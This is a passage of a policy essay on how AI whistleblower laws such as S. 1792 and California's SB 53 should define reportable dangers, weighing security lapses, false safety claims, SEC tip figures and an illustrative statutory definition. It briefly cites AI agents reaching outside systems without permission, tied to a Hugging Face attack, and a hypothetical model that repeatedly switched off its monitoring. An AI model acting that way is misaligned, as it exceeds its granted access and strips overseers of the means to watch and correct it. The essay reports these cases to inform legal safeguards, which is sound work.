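A drafter can avoid most of this dispute by covering rights only through the part of the definition on violations of law, and making that part broad. Gitau and colleagues would extend S. 1792 to violations of state AI laws, since California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have passed or considered laws on AI disclosure, safety or discrimination. They concede that this would complicate a federal statute. But the federal Whistleblower Protection Act already covers a violation of "any law", without distinguishing between federal and state law. Ganz and Koch recommend mentioning violations even where an older statute covers them, because a new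 law may protect people the older one omits, such as the staff of outside firms that test models.

An employee could then report a model that discriminated or deceived voters, but only if a legislature had prohibited what it did. She still couldn't report entrenched inequality or most propaganda to a regulator, which would disappoint the letter's signers.

### Security lapses and false safety claims

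A definition should mention poor security separately because it leads to disaster only if someone steals a model and then misuses it. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a model, and then a 5% chance of causing a disaster with it, the overall chance is 0.5%, and a judge might dismiss the danger as remote. S. 1792 avoids this calculation because its test is only whether someone could acquire the technology. LawAI reads the bill as covering "algorithmic secrets" as well as model weights, and a new definition should expressly include both.

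A drafter could exclude warnings about thefts that would hurt only shareholders by limiting the category to systems capable of causing serious harm. The employee would then have to show what the system can do, but not how likely anyone is to steal or misuse it.

An employee can recognise a false safety claim more easily than a danger, because she can compare what the company said with what she has seen. AIWI praised the early draft of SB 53 for covering misleading statements about how a company manages critical risks, and thought this would discourage "safety theater", in which companies claim safeguards they haven't built. A company could respond by making fewer claims, so covering false claims works best alongside a duty to publish, like the one California imposes on large developers.

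Breaches of a company's internal policies are a weaker basis for a definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that advised Governor Newsom, argues for protecting more than reports of illegality, giving the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. LawAI recommended omitting the reference to internal policies and looking instead at how serious and likely the risk is. This is sound advice, because employees of a company with a strict policy would otherwise have more to report than those of a careless rival with no policy. A published promise is different, because customers and officials may rely on it.

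### Who may change the list

If the definition includes a list of examples, someone has to keep it up to date. Legislatures are slow to do this. The UK Parliament drew up its list of reportable wrongdoing in 1998 and didn't add sexual harassment until 2026. A regulator could update a list within weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, it could have added AI agents that access outside systems without permission.

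The objection to letting a regulator control the list of examples is that officials would decide when a company may dismiss its staff, and a later administration could empty the list. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator add examples but not remove them, and leave the general definition to the legislature. Additions should apply only to retaliation that happens after the regulator publishes them, because companies could not have followed them earlier.

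Whoever updates the list of reportable dangers needs to know what it leaves out. Ganz and Koch want the authorities that handle whistleblowers' complaints to publish anonymised figures on how many they receive and what happens to them. If those figures also counted warnings that fell outside the definition, legislators could see which other dangers employees had tried to report.

### Would a broad definition produce too many reports?

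Opponents of a broad definition can point to the number of tips the SEC receives, which was about 27,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm Phillips & Cohen puts the 2024 total at about 24,980. The same two people submitted most of the tips in 2024 and nearly half of them in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tips | About 25,000 | About 27,000 |
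| Tips from two people | Over 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | Under 11,000 | About 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |

Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, which added to the regulator's work. But a narrower definition of securities fraud would probably not have discouraged two people who together sent more than 30 tips a day. A regulator can handle repeated submissions much more directly, for example by grouping them.

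The awards don't show how many tips were useful. The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, and a case may end years after the tip that started it. In 2025 it refused awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme, but it barred those five for frivolous or unconnected claims for awards, so even that figure is little evidence of the quality of the tips. Ganz and Koch cite better evidence that tips are worth reading: whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, and internal audits only 16.5%. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for AI dangers, because a disaster that a warning prevented, unlike a fraud, leaves no loss to trace.

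The SEC's totals are also a poor forecast of how many reports an AI law would bring in. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, while S. 1792 offers no direct reward, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. The SEC also accepts tips from anywhere in the world. AIWI estimated that only "hundreds or low thousands" of people would be in a position to report the risks covered by the early draft of SB 53. If there were 2,000 of them and one in 20 reported each year, the state would receive 100 reports a year, or about two a week.

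Each of those reports might take far longer to assess than a typical tip about fraud. If an expert needed two weeks for each, the state would need four or five full-time experts. It could afford them but might not be able to hire them. A law like S. 1792, which covers almost anyone whose employer uses AI, could produce many more reports. The number of reports probably depends more on how many people the law protects than on which dangers they may report.

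Employees can already write to a regulator, such as the Attorney General, about trivial concerns, and narrowing the definition wouldn't stop them. It would only let their employers punish them for doing so, and that prospect would also silence some people with serious warnings.

### Disagreements and secrets

A broad definition might also protect employees who merely dislike their company's decisions, or whose beliefs are eccentric. On Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI discussed a Google employee who believed that one of the company's AI models was sentient. Bullock said current law would not protect him because he was reporting neither a violation nor a "substantial and specific danger," a phrase meant to filter out some claims. A definition limited to dangers to people would exclude his claim even if the model was sentient.

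An engineer who thinks her company has accepted too much risk is a harder case. A definition that leaves out policy disagreements would exclude her report even if the danger is real. A better definition would require facts that a regulator can check before forming its own view, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past the company's safeguards.

Companies' concern about secrets is legitimate, but restricting which dangers employees may report does little to address it. An employee who reports a suspected violation may have to reveal just as much about a model as one who reports a danger that breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests two more useful limits, on who receives information and how much detail it contains, though it discusses what companies, not employees, should disclose. Sensitive commercial information can go to the government at little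 risk if the government keeps it secure. The public can have a general description of a risk, but the details of a particular vulnerability should first go to people who can fix it.

### A different scope for each recipient

A drafter can therefore let the range of reportable subjects shrink as the audience grows.

| Recipient | What an employee may report |
|---|---|
| Her employer | Any good-faith concern about risk from the company's AI |
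| A regulator or legislator | A suspected violation, a substantial danger or a false safety claim |
| The public | One of those three, if it is grave and imminent or if officials have failed to act |

Some companies already accept something like the first row. Microsoft's framework for managing the risks of its most capable models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees raise concerns about the framework itself and about "AI governance at Microsoft more broadly", with protection from retaliation. A stricter test is fair for reports to a newspaper, because a mistake there harms the company much more.

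Reformers disagree about the last row, and Ganz and Koch seem to have taken both sides. In July 2026 they advised American legislators not to protect public disclosure. In the same month, in amendments to S. 1792 written with two others, they recommended protecting it where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is "imminent and serious". The second position is better. If a company is about to release a model that helps with making a pathogen, and the regulator hasn't answered a biologist's report, a law that forbids the biologist to tell anyone else protects only the company.

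The main objection to a scope that varies by recipient is that an employee has to classify her concern before she reports it. AIWI made this criticism of the early draft of SB 53, which left employees to assess the scale of a risk on their own. Three sets of subjects could make this harder, since she would need to know which set her concern belonged to as well as how serious it was.

The broad internal category partly resolves this objection, because an employee who has seen something odd can ask about it at work without deciding what it is. It helps less if she distrusts her managers or they already know, because she must then classify the risk alone. AIWI proposed an advisory service that could help potential whistleblowers judge the scale of a risk, with legal protection for consulting it. A drafter could also protect an employee who reports to the wrong recipient by reasonable mistake.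 Without that protection, the objection is strong enough to justify a single definition for every recipient except the public.

### An illustrative definition

The following definition is only an illustration and comes from no statute or bill. It is for reports to regulators and legislators.

> The law protects a person who reports information that she reasonably believes shows:
>
> (a) a violation of any law through the development, sale or use of an AI system;
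>
> (b) a substantial danger to human life, health or safety from an identified AI system or practice, including any security lapse that could let someone steal a system capable of causing such harm; or
>
> (c) a materially false or misleading public statement by a developer about the safety or security of its AI systems.
>
> A danger may be substantial because the harm is likely or would be severe. It need not be unlawful, imminent or confined to one event.

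An employee whose company is about to release a model that has repeatedly switched off its monitoring might put the chance of mass harm at 1%. Part (b) covers her, because she can identify the model and the harm would be severe enough to make up for the low probability. But the definition gives no minimum probability, so if a colleague reads the same transcripts and puts the chance at 0.01%, neither he nor his lawyer can be sure that he qualifies. Adding a minimum would fix this, but it would require figures that nobody has.

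The definition would have given more protection than most existing laws to an employee who warned in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents could reach outside systems, but she still couldn't have relied on it. Part (b) would have covered her only if she had good reason to expect harm to people, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Part (a) would have left the same doubt as existing law about whether anyone had committed a crime. Adding "serious damage to property or computer systems" would protect her, but it would also cover many ordinary software faults that cost customers money.

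Part (b) doesn't cover an employee who finds that people widely use her company's model to produce lawful political falsehoods. Part (c) covers her if the company has told the public that its safeguards prevent this and she knows they don't. If the company has made no such claim, she has nothing to report to a regulator, even though her evidence is the same. She can only report it internally, where the people who read her report may be the ones who decided to say nothing publicly. This result is arbitrary, but it is probably better than asking a judge which political claims are dangerous.
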